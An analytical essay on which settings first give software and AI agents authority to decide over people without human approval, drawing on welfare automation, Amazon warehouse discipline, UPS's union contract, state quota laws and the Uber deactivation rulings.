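# Which settings will first give autonomous AI systems real decision authority

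## Decision authority, the power to object, and the claim under test

Software has decision authority when its output takes effect on someone without a person first approving it. A program that closes a courier's account or stops a benefit payment has this authority, while one that shows a supervisor which parcels are late does not. According to *The Digital Poorhouse* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, people still made nearly all the major decisions about employment, mortgages, insurance, credit and government services in the 1970s, but machines have since taken over much of that work. AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages, widen the range of decisions that software can make.

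One claim about how this authority spreads is that software first gets to decide alone where the people affected have the least power to object. The operator is the organisation that deploys the software and sets how much it may decide. The affected person is the worker, customer, claimant or bystander on whom the decision falls. Their interests in checking the software differ, since the operator pays for the checks and mistakes often harm the affected person.

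Adoption is separate from decision authority, because an organisation adopts a tool when it uses the tool at all, whether or not the tool decides anything alone. A bank whose staff all draft letters with a language model has adopted AI widely and given it no authority. A benefits agency with an old rule-based program that suspends payments overnight has given software a great deal of authority, even though it may own nothing that anyone would call AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that the label matters little, because many of the same political questions arise whether a deep neural network or a simple regression produces the output. Figures on how many firms use AI therefore do not show who will first be subject to its decisions.

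### Five levels of decision authority

When a benefits office's software finds that a claimant's declared income does not match the tax records, the office can choose how much to let the software do about it.

| Level | What the software does | What follows for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | The mismatch goes into a file that staff may or may not open |
| 2 | Recommends | A clerk sees a proposal to stop the payment, and decides |
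| 3 | Acts unless stopped | The payment stops on Friday unless a clerk cancels the order |
| 4 | Acts subject to appeal to a person | The payment stops, and the claimant can take the case to someone able to restore it |
| 5 | Acts with no practical appeal | The payment stops, and nobody able to restore it will look at the case |

Decision authority begins at level 3, where a clerk still has a chance to notice a mistake before it does damage. The larger change for the claimant comes at level 4, because she then has to notice the mistake herself, work out what went wrong and find the right person after the money has stopped.

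An operator's written procedures may differ from what happens in practice. Human review here means that a person with the time, information and standing to change a decision examines it, so a clerk with forty seconds per case does not provide it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scored calls to a child-abuse hotline. The scores were meant only to support the screeners' own judgement, which is level 2. But in her 2018 Jotwell review of Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet noted that Eubanks saw caseworkers adjusting their own estimates of risk to match the model's. If enough screeners do this, the software is in effect making the decisions, even though the rules have not changed.

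The line between levels 4 and 5 can be unclear in the same way. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires jobseekers to report their activities on a digital dashboard. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, the UN special rapporteur Philip Alston (2019) says a missed obligation can suspend their payments without a human decision maker. That places the system above level 2. Whether it is at level 4 or level 5 depends on what happens when a jobseeker without internet access tries to reach a person.

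Another, better-known five-level scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), instead measures autonomy, defined as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. "Operator" here means a user at the keyboard, not the deploying organisation. At the lowest level, the user plans and drives the work and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

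Their running example is an agent that researches and writes a report. At the observer level, it searches the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished document without help. The agent is fully autonomous for its user but has no authority over anyone else, because nobody loses a job or a payment when the document appears. The benefits program, by contrast, follows one fixed rule, has almost no tools and would make a poor agent, but its output affects thousands of people. Anthropic's data on coding agents concern autonomy in the user-centred sense, so a long unattended run does not by itself show authority over other people.

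One argument by Feng and colleagues does apply here. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a strong agent can ask permission before each step, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a narrow task. If they are right, an organisation chooses a system's level of autonomy, and it makes sense to ask what leads it to choose a higher or lower one.

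### Exit, voice and appeal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation's performance declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Legal appeal is a third way, through which a person can get a decision reversed by someone with a duty to hear the case. An affected person's power to object is her combined ability to leave, complain collectively, or get the decision reversed.

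People hold these powers in very different combinations. An online shopper can exit easily and hardly needs the other powers. A unionised worker may find it hard to leave but has a strong collective voice. A welfare claimant can't get state benefits elsewhere, so exit means going without them, and she depends on voice and appeal.

Exit and voice also interfere with each other. Hirschman argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation keeps those least likely to complain. Two examples in Tushnet's review fit this pattern, because the people best able to object have left the system. Families with money in Allegheny County use private services for mental health and addiction treatment, so they leave no record for the county's software to score. Wealthier air travellers in the United States can pay to skip part of the ordinary security screening.

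Appeal has its own weaknesses. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on American states that used algorithms to make decisions. Some states did not tell people that a decision existed, some explained it inadequately, and some gave too little information about how to appeal. People treated this way have grounds to sue, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights keep them out of court. Private companies often offer less. Lyons and colleagues also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Some platforms had no review process, and many users who appealed got no instructions beforehand or no answer afterwards.

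All this is relevant to the contest rate, the share of wrong decisions that affected people challenge. The survey does not measure this rate, because some of the 230 may have appealed correct decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that processing is automated when it runs without human intervention. It lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and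 contest the decision. Where a law authorises the processing, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies mostly act under statutes, so a claimant's protection depends heavily on the particular statute.

The recording and recommending levels fall outside Article 22 as long as a person really decides, and acting with or without appeal falls inside it when the effects are serious enough. Article 22 doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, which matters for the clerk with forty seconds per case. It also doesn't specify what the review must look like. Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but leaves the manner of that review open.

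Who Article 22 protects also depends on whether it is a right or a ban. A right that must be invoked helps people who know about it and have time to use it. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, treats the first paragraph as a prohibition in principle, and on that reading it should also protect people who don't invoke it. The rules are also changing. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

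### Where the claim comes from

The idea that the state tries things on poor people that it would not try on others predates the software. Alston traces it to the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wrote in 1965 that American welfare recipients faced procedures and controls not imposed on other citizens and were all too easily regulated.

Eubanks gave the idea its present form with the phrase "low rights environments", which she was using some years before her book. In an article about surveillance for *The American Prospect*, which Michigan Radio quoted in *Technology & Opportunity* (2014), she applied it to poor communities, repressive social programmes, dictatorial regimes, and military and intelligence operations. She wrote that these share "low expectations of political accountability and transparency". One woman told her that the electronic cards used to pay food benefits were great,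 except that social services used them "as a tracking device".

Eubanks's 2018 book turned the observation into something closer to a prediction. She argued that systems are tested on poor people first because they live in low-rights environments, and that "systems first designed for the poor will eventually be used on everyone".

Her evidence supports a weaker claim. The book examines three American systems: automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, the matching of homeless people to housing in Los Angeles, and the hotline scores in Allegheny County. Only Indiana set out to remove most caseworkers. Tushnet observed that humans kept a good deal of discretion in Los Angeles. In Allegheny County, the software advised. Those two cases show software measuring and ranking poor people more clearly than they show it deciding alone. All three cases also concern services for poor people, and without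 a comparison group of better-off people, the book cannot establish which group faced such systems first.

Eubanks proposed that designers ask whether anyone would tolerate their tool if it were aimed at people who are not poor. Tushnet also thought this test too optimistic, at least for targeting by private companies, "which we barely resist". If better-off people also put up with automated treatment, they may differ less from the poor than the claim requires.

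Alston made the claim most directly in his 2019 report to the UN General Assembly. He wrote that because many welfare recipients are deprived and powerless, governments impose conditions and intrusions on them that better-off people would never accept. He based this judgement on country visits and some 60 submissions, and did not test it against programmes for the better-off. It is also not wholly independent of Eubanks, whose book he cites as pioneering. He added that people can lose the chance to object in advance when officials treat going digital as an administrative matter, and he had learned of departments where officials took crucial decisions on this basis without any significant policy discussion.

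In the same report, Alston also gave three other reasons why welfare is an "attractive entry point" for digital government. Two concern its size, since welfare takes a large share of the budget and affects a large part of the population. The third is that digitising welfare is easy to present as benign.

Lazar's account explains why the matter deserves attention even when the software works well. He is concerned with power over others, which one party has when it can significantly affect another's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. He measures this power by degree (how strong the effects are), scope (how much of a person's life they cover) and concentration (how many people one party holds power over), and argues that automation increases all three. His example for degree is a car lease. A lender who once had to pursue a missed payment through unreliable debt collection can now have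 the car disable itself until payments resume. The penalty on paper may be no harsher, but it is now nearly certain, and a borrower has to take that into account.

Lazar then asks whether any such power serves justified ends, whether those who hold it follow proper procedures, and whether they are the right people to hold it. The chance to contest a decision is part of proper procedure. On his account, a level 5 system with very few errors could still be wrong if people cannot contest its decisions, because good results do not make up for missing procedure. His account does not predict where automation will come first. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, add that automating a decision usually brings in outside experts and vendors, who then make substantive policy choices. The party that chooses the error rate may therefore not be the one that answers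 the complaints.

### A simple cost model

The following simple model sets out the mechanism step by step, which neither Eubanks nor Alston does. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it assumes that human review catches every error.

An operator can pay a person to review each decision before it takes effect. Let k be the cost of one review and p the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. Let c be the contest rate and L what a contested error costs the operator in staff time, repayment and legal fees. Finally, r is the loss that the operator bears from an error even if nobody complains. Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × (c × L + r). An operator who looks only at its own costs keeps review as long as

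k < p × (c × L + r)

and drops it when the review costs more than the expected loss.

Suppose review costs $4 per decision, the software is wrong 5% of the time, a contested error costs the operator $500, and an uncontested error costs it nothing. If affected people challenge 2% of wrong decisions, the expected loss without review is 0.05 × 0.02 × $500, or $0.50 per decision, so the operator drops review. If they challenge 40%, the expected loss is $10, so the operator keeps it. The break-even contest rate is 16%. Over 100,000 decisions, the software makes 5,000 errors at any contest rate. At the 2% rate, the operator saves $400,000 on reviewers and pays $50,000 for 100 complaints, while 4,900 people live with a wrong decision whose harm to them the calculation leaves out.

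The model also implies an order in which groups lose review. If software starts out bad and improves, each group loses review when the error rate falls below a threshold that depends on how often the group objects.

| Contest rate | Error rate below which the operator drops review |
|---|---|
| 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% |

On these numbers, an operator would let software decide alone for the group that objects least while it was still wrong in nearly four cases out of ten, but would wait until it was right 98% of the time before doing the same for the group that objects most. The numbers illustrate Eubanks's prediction that the same systems eventually reach everyone, but reach the people who object least first, when the systems are least accurate.

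The result also depends on r, the operator's loss from each error whether or not anyone complains. If r is more than $80, review pays for itself even when the contest rate is zero, as it does for a software firm whose own product breaks. The term can also be negative, because a wrongly refused benefit saves the agency money. If that saving is $300 per error, the expected loss at a 40% contest rate is minus $5, so review never pays. The negative case has practical relevance, since Alston observed that governments digitising welfare have often made deep cuts to the welfare budget at the same time.

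Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Reviewers miss things, and if they catch only half the errors, the break-even contest rate doubles to 32%. Feng and colleagues point out that people can even make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. The operator also influences the contest rate, because it writes the notice and staffs the telephone line. If it makes complaining harder, it lowers c and weakens its own reason for paying reviewers. Errors also come in batches, since one faulty rule may wrong thousands of people in the same way. A single successful lawsuit can then cover all of them, so even a very low contest rate becomes expensive.

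The closest evidence to a direct observation of the mechanism comes from Indiana, which moved to a hybrid of software and staff after a backlash against wrongful denials. According to Tushnet's summary, people quoted by Eubanks suggested that the change brought back almost enough caseworkers for people who complain, but not enough for those who can't. This is what we would expect from the model, but the evidence is only the impressions of a few people in one state.

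### Rival explanations

Other factors could produce the same pattern. Most of them can be expressed within the inequality, so the disagreement is largely about which term varies most across settings. The claim under test is that c varies most.

| Explanation | Place in the model | Prediction that differs from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Digital measurement: software decides where complete electronic records already exist | Lowers p | Well-recorded professionals come before poorly recorded labourers |
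| Volume: the cost of building the software spreads over many similar decisions | Outside the formula, as a fixed cost | Large programmes for comfortable people come before small programmes for poor people |
| Cheap reversal: someone can undo a mistake in minutes | Lowers L and r | Operators keep review for irreversible decisions, even over people who never complain |
| Labour cost: reviewers' time is expensive | Raises k | Authority grows when reviewers' pay rises, with contest rates unchanged |

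Each has some support. Alston's remarks on the size of welfare programmes support volume. Where there are many low-stakes decisions to make, Feng and colleagues recommend agents that seek approval only for consequential steps, which supports both volume and easy reversal. Lazar notes that manual surveillance takes a lot of labour and money, while automated surveillance takes little of either.

Digital measurement best separates the effect of data quality from that of the power to object. Records about poor people are often worse than records about others. Alston mentions systems that assume readable fingerprints, which many lifelong manual workers do not have. Software should get authority over poor people late if data quality matters most, but early, and with more errors, if the power to object matters more.

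The claim is hard to test because these features tend to occur together. A welfare programme with a million claimants has high volume, electronic records, costly caseworkers and people who seldom appeal, so its automation fits nearly every explanation and does not help to choose between them. Settings with only some of the features are more informative. Banks let software block suspicious card payments without a clerk approving each one, even though many of their customers can complain loudly or move their money elsewhere. The claim does not predict this, but high volume, good records and blocks that a phone call can lift explain it.

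## Warehouses: software that sets the pace and issues warnings

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, rating staff or disciplining them. Amazon's American warehouses, which employ more than 740,000 people, are a well-documented example because a labour dispute and a Senate inquiry revealed many of the company's internal rules.

The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 current and former workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. Because the workers volunteered, their accounts are better evidence of how the system can treat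 people than of how often it does.

### From the first scan to dismissal

Software gives workers many of their instructions directly. At a delivery station in New York, a worker scans a package and a light shows which of four shelf levels it goes on. In buildings with robots, workers stay at a station and move items between bins and tall robotised containers. No person approves the individual instructions, so the software has decision authority, though a single instruction matters little to the worker. Managers can still move people between jobs. Some buildings rotate staff to rest tired muscles, but several workers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers rotated them inconsistently.

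The scans also produce a running record of each worker's speed and pauses.

| Measure | What it counts | Examples that workers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks per hour | Up to 350 items stored, 450 picked, or 600 small packages sealed |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 13 seconds for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off without a valid reason, once it totals 30 minutes, or time logged on but inactive | 48 minutes in one shift |
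| Time off task | Unknown idle time that totals more than an hour in a shift | None |

A worker who seals 600 packages an hour repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Targets differ between buildings and seasons, and many come from Amazon's corporate systems. In at least several warehouses, junior managers have to speak to the slowest workers on every shift. The managers can coach someone who falls behind, but they are themselves held responsible for the results. One manager said her superiors confronted her when she skipped these talks.

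Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. Its lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee that it compares each worker every week with others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. In a group of 400 pickers, that makes 20 people eligible for discipline every week, however fast the group works. Under an internal document from 2020, a worker's rate also had to be no more than half the expected rate, so a fast group might have nobody eligible. The committee did not know whether Amazon still applied this second condition.

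Managers have more discretion over idle time. In December 2023, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time explained that he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in a warehouse of a million square feet, and gave him a written warning for the other 34. The software measured the idle time and the manager decided how to respond, which is level 2 on the scale of decision authority. But these conversations sometimes happen more than ten days after the idle time, when a worker may no longer remember why he stopped. One worker kept a timer running on her watch, and another carried a notebook, so they could explain their idle time if asked.

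Documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore suggest that software had more authority there. In September 2018, a company lawyer responded to a complaint in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes over union rights. The Verge obtained the letter and published its contents in April 2019. CBS News reported that the lawyer described a system that generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of the site's workforce, for inefficiency.

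According to KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, managers could stop a warning if the worker's explanation satisfied them. That is level 3, where the software acts unless someone intervenes. The lawyer wrote that the system automatically fired workers after several warnings, but Amazon denied this. Its spokesperson said in Business Insider's *Amazon’s warehouse-worker tracking system can automatically pick people to fire* (2019) that the software prepared the termination papers, but a supervisor had to agree, and the worker could appeal to a panel of peers or to the site's general manager.

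The lawyer's account puts dismissal at level 4, and the spokesperson's puts it at level 2. The most useful number for deciding between them would be how often supervisors rejected dismissals that the software had prepared. If they almost never did, their approval was a formality.

Supervisors may not always have looked closely. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon had dismissed people who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. A supervisor who checked the file would probably have noticed the leave. The number of cases also limits how much attention each one can get. In a separate NLRB case, Amazon said that handing over the thousands of disciplinary notices it had issued in a year would be "unduly burdensome", according to Claims Journal.

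Managers also put pressure on workers. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused discipline for slow work and for errors. An internal team noticed that managers then wrote up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers may therefore have replaced some of the system's warnings with their own.

Differences within one building also complicate the claim that software first gets authority where people are least able to object. Amazon told the committee that its discipline for slow work covers only a minority of fulfilment-centre staff, who are entry-level workers in certain jobs. The committee describes rate, takt time and idle time as measures for people with a computer at their workstation. Colleagues in less closely measured jobs may have no more power to object, so who faces automatic discipline probably depends partly on what data is available.

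### Whether the pace injures people

Amazon's warehouse workers get hurt more often than other warehouse workers. Counting injuries that needed more than first aid or kept someone from normal work, the company reported 6.54 per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for all American warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee excluded Amazon from the industry figure and found that the company's rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

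Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people in that category, so the comparison is largely with its own warehouses.

These figures come from injury records that employers keep under federal rules. They show a difference between companies but not its cause. Amazon's jobs and buildings differ from those of other firms in many ways, and a human foreman who enforced 600 packages an hour might cause just as many injuries.

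The pause in discipline is more informative, because it removed a penalty for slowness while the warehouses kept running. Project Soteria, an internal Amazon team, studied the pause alongside another pandemic policy that gave workers more time off. The team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, which ABC News also reported in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Two years later, the team again found a link between speed and injuries, and Amazon rejected the team's proposal to slow the work in the jobs it had studied.

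Amazon had another team audit the finding, and that team suggested that the injuries came from workers' "frailty" and their underlying likelihood of getting hurt. Amazon defended this analysis to the committee. Soteria's evidence is still more direct than a comparison between companies, but the pandemic changed staffing, orders and working conditions at the same time. The committee also had few of the underlying documents, so outsiders can't easily check the statistical work.

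Amazon called the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and argued that, if it were right, injuries would have risen as the work got faster. The company's injury rate did fall by more than a quarter between 2019 and 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% above 2017's. The rate fell from 9.01 to 6.59 in 2020, when Amazon paused discipline, and rose to 7.64 in 2021. This fits Soteria's finding, though it also fits other effects of the pandemic. The later decline doesn't isolate the effect of speed either. In 2022, for example, Amazon redesigned the workstations for one job in some warehouses and expected this to cut the risk factors for back injuries by up to 53%.

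Washington State cited Amazon for hazards that it linked to the pace of work, but a judge later overturned the citations.

Project Elderwand, another internal study, from 2021, may be the most telling episode about who holds authority. Its team worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose, and designed a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it. The company could have used its tracking to enforce a maximum pace as well as a minimum one, so enforcing only the minimum was its own choice.

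### What France and UPS allowed the software to do

Amazon also uses scanners in France, so European law offers one comparison. In November 2019, the French data regulator, CNIL, inspected two warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. In December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics subsidiary €32 million.

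Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, describes three measurements that the regulator had held unlawful and the court allowed:

- A "stow machine gun" alert appears when a worker storing goods scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart. The court accepted that this helps to find misplaced goods and does not force anyone to work faster.
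- An idle-time record begins after a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes in a row.
- A latency record covers scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

The court still found it unlawful to keep every quality and productivity indicator for 31 days, because Amazon had not shown why it needed them for so long. Amazon did not contest some other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policies.

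The ruling mostly concerns which data Amazon may collect and keep. *Employee monitoring* (2024), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, lists the GDPR articles behind the fine. They cover general principles, lawful processing, information and security. Article 22, on decisions based solely on automated processing, is not among them. French workers gained some protection against old records, but the case did not settle how much a manager must do before a warning takes effect.

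Germany's Works Constitution Act lets works councils elected by staff co-determine the use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Comparing how often idle-time records lead to warnings in German and American warehouses would therefore test the claim better than the French fine does.

The clearest limit on authority comes from an American union contract. UPS tracks its drivers by GPS and telematics, sensors that report how and where a vehicle moves. The Teamsters union represents the company's drivers and warehouse staff. Its *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) bars UPS from disciplining an employee based solely on information from these systems, or from any successor that similarly tracks movements, except for dishonesty intended as fraud. For other offences that could lead to dismissal, the company needs direct observation or other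 corroborating evidence.

The contract also limits warnings. Before UPS issues one based solely on tracking, someone must have already spoken to the employee about an identical infraction. UPS must disable the recording functions of cameras that face the driver and may not use sensors aimed at drivers in any disciplinary process. Workers can file a grievance, and unresolved cases can go to a national panel with equal numbers of company and union members, then to binding arbitration.

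The union's summary overstates the gains. The Teamsters (2023) told members that the new language prevents any discipline based solely on technology, but did not mention the exception for dishonesty. The summary also describes bargaining over the introduction of drones and driverless vehicles, but the agreement requires only six months' notice and bargaining over their effects.

Amazon and UPS use different tools, and arbitrators might disagree about whether a count of items per hour "tracks movements" as a GPS trace of a van does. The companies also differ in who bears the consequences of mistakes, since an experienced driver may be harder to replace than a newly hired packer. But the 2023 version of the clause protects "employees" from "discipline", while the earlier version protected "drivers" from "discharge". It now covers part-time staff inside the buildings, who start at $21 an hour,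 which suggests that union bargaining matters as well as the value of experienced drivers.

UPS workers have a strong union but still face extensive tracking, and their contract acknowledges past problems with how the company used the technology. The union mainly won a limit on what the company may do to a worker because of the data. This fits the claim about authority better than any claim about where firms adopt monitoring.

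### The quota laws of California and New York

American states have mostly taken another approach and regulated the pace. California's Assembly Bill 701, signed in September 2021, took effect in 2022. According to Safety+Health's *New California law expands protections for warehouse workers*, it covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. They must disclose their quotas and may not use algorithms that interfere with rest periods, bathroom breaks or safety rules.

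The state used the law against Amazon in May 2024, announcing penalties of $5,901,700 for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 per violation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024). KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 people worked there without the required notices between October 2023 and March 2024. The penalties come to about $2,000 per worker.

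Amazon appealed and repeated that it has no fixed quotas, Fortune (2024) reported. The distinction matters because, if discipline depends on a weekly ranking, the speed a worker needs depends on how fast her colleagues work, and she cannot know it in advance. A law that requires written notice of a numerical quota fits such a system badly. But Amazon also posted numerical targets. One worker gave the Senate HELP Committee a photograph of a whiteboard with targets of 250 and 600 packages an hour, and the committee's staff saw a similar board during a tour in Maryland.

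New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act took effect in June 2023. Under the act, Insurance Journal (2023) reported, employers must give current and former workers data on their work speed, and may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely for missing a quota that the employer had not disclosed or that left no time for proper breaks. *New York Seeks to Minimize Injuries Among Warehouse Employees* (Sanchez-Orona, 2025) describes a law the state added in December 2024, which requires employers to run injury-reduction programmes. According to the law firm Seyfarth, these programmes include training and evaluations of jobs for ergonomic risks.

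In the cost model, access to speed data should raise the contest rate, because a worker with her own figures can challenge a mistaken warning. But neither state's quota rules require a person to approve discipline for missing a quota that is disclosed and otherwise lawful. The No Robot Bosses Act, a federal bill that the committee endorsed, would bar employers from relying exclusively on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and would require employers to explain how to appeal.

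There is much less evidence on whether the quota laws have made work safer or slower. *The Human Toll* (2024), a report by NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, uses federal data up to 2022. It found 8.8 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in New York warehouses, against 5.7 nationally. The data predate New York's quota law, so they provide a baseline for measuring its effect. Amazon's overall injury rate fell from 6.97 in 2022 to 6.54 in 2023, but that figure combines states with and without such laws. California's citations show that its regulator enforced the disclosure rule, but not whether the pace of work has changed.

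### Robots, agents and bargaining in 2026

Robots make work easier to measure, because people who stay at a station all shift leave a more complete record than people who walk the aisles. Robots can also direct staff in a limited sense, since the next container to arrive determines what a picker does next. Managers can still make the decisions about warnings and dismissals.

An AI agent could take over the step where managers now have the most discretion, asking workers about their idle time and deciding which minutes to excuse. It might be faster and more consistent than a manager who raises the matter ten days late. But if its warnings took effect without anyone's approval, the process would move from level 2 to level 3 or 4, and a worker with an unusual medical reason would depend even more on the appeal.

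Workers' ability to bargain over such a change is still in dispute. In June 2026, an NLRB judge ruled that Amazon had broken federal law by refusing to recognise a union, and ordered it to bargain with the Teamsters at a delivery centre in San Francisco (Dent, 2026, *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters*). According to Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*, the case may let the board's Republican majority reconsider the standard for such orders. If the order survives and the union wins a clause like the one at UPS, Amazon would have to run its software under different limits in San Francisco than at its non-union sites. That would allow a much closer comparison than the one between Amazon and UPS.

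## Ride-hailing and delivery: software that assigns work and closes accounts

Uber drivers and Deliveroo couriers mostly have only an app directing them, whereas Amazon's warehouse workers also have a supervisor in the building. The platforms usually treat these drivers and couriers as self-employed contractors. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Algorithmic management began in this kind of work and later spread to ordinary workplaces, according to the review of earlier research in *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025). The platforms are therefore a good place to see which decisions companies hand to software first.

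### From a ride request to a driver's pay

To choose a driver for each ride request, Uber's software groups the nearest drivers and passengers into a batch and works out the best pairing within the group, according to ComplyCloud, a compliance company. The best pairing doesn't always send a passenger the closest driver. Suppose Ana is 2 minutes from a passenger at the station and 3 minutes from another at the museum, while Ben is 4 minutes from the station and 10 from the museum. If Ana goes to the station and Ben to the museum, the passengers wait 12 minutes in total. If the drivers swap, the total falls to 7. But if the passenger at the station wants a long ride to the airport, Ana loses the better fare and probably never learns of it.

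The software also sets the price of each trip, passengers rate the driver afterwards, and other programs look for signs of fraud. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with drivers in the United Kingdom, used an earnings profile and a "fraud probability score" for its drivers when allocating work and fares, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, which supported drivers in court against Ola and Uber. The drivers' union ADCU says a Dutch court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

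Nobody could approve every match in the few seconds available, so software must have the authority to assign trips. A single match matters little, but the effects add up. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned this way about Uber's pricing in 2023, describing fares as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" for drivers' income. In a 2026 class action, WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 of the GDPR by setting pay and assigning trips without human involvement.

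### Dismissal by switching off an account

Deactivation, in which a platform suspends or closes a worker's account, is the clearest early case of dismissal by software. Drivers get their work through the app, so a platform can dismiss them by blocking their accounts, after which the app offers them no more trips. In a warehouse, somebody still has to tell the worker and collect her badge after the software has prepared the dismissal papers.

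The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's account closures for fraud in 2023, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company in August 2026 over suspensions for suspected fraud and over low ratings. Uber disputes much of what they found.

| Decision | What the authorities found | Uber's account |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | No human took part | Suspensions were usually brief, and drivers could dispute them |
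| Permanent closure for low ratings | The computer sometimes closed accounts alone | Uber never automated permanent closures |
| Permanent closure for fraud | In three cases out of four, Uber had not shown real human review | Two trained employees had to agree |

Uber and the authorities disagree about permanent closures, and their positions span almost the whole scale of decision authority. Uber says the software only recommended the closures, which would be level 2. The authorities say it acted alone. That would put the closures in the court case at level 5, since the drivers also had no recourse within the company. Uber had told them that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts.

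### What the reviewers in Krakow did

The court case began with four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Three of them received messages that did not specify what they had done. Uber said in its defence that software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then examined the case. Their protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq.

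The Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the judges did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act". The risk team worked remotely from Krakow, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had or how they influenced the outcome. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

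One driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. The same driver also failed to show that Uber had wrongly withheld information about automated decisions. The other three drivers won on both points. A platform that has a real conversation with a driver before closing an account may therefore have fewer duties to explain its software.

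The value of Uber's rule that two people must agree to a closure depends on what information they can see. If each reviewer independently catches half of the software's mistakes, together they catch three quarters, because either one can stop the closure. If both rely on the same summary from the software, they'll tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second reviewer adds little.

The judges found too little evidence of real review, but they did not find that the Krakow team approved everything. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what Uber could prove than of what the team did. Figures on how often the team cleared flagged drivers would have been an obvious defence.

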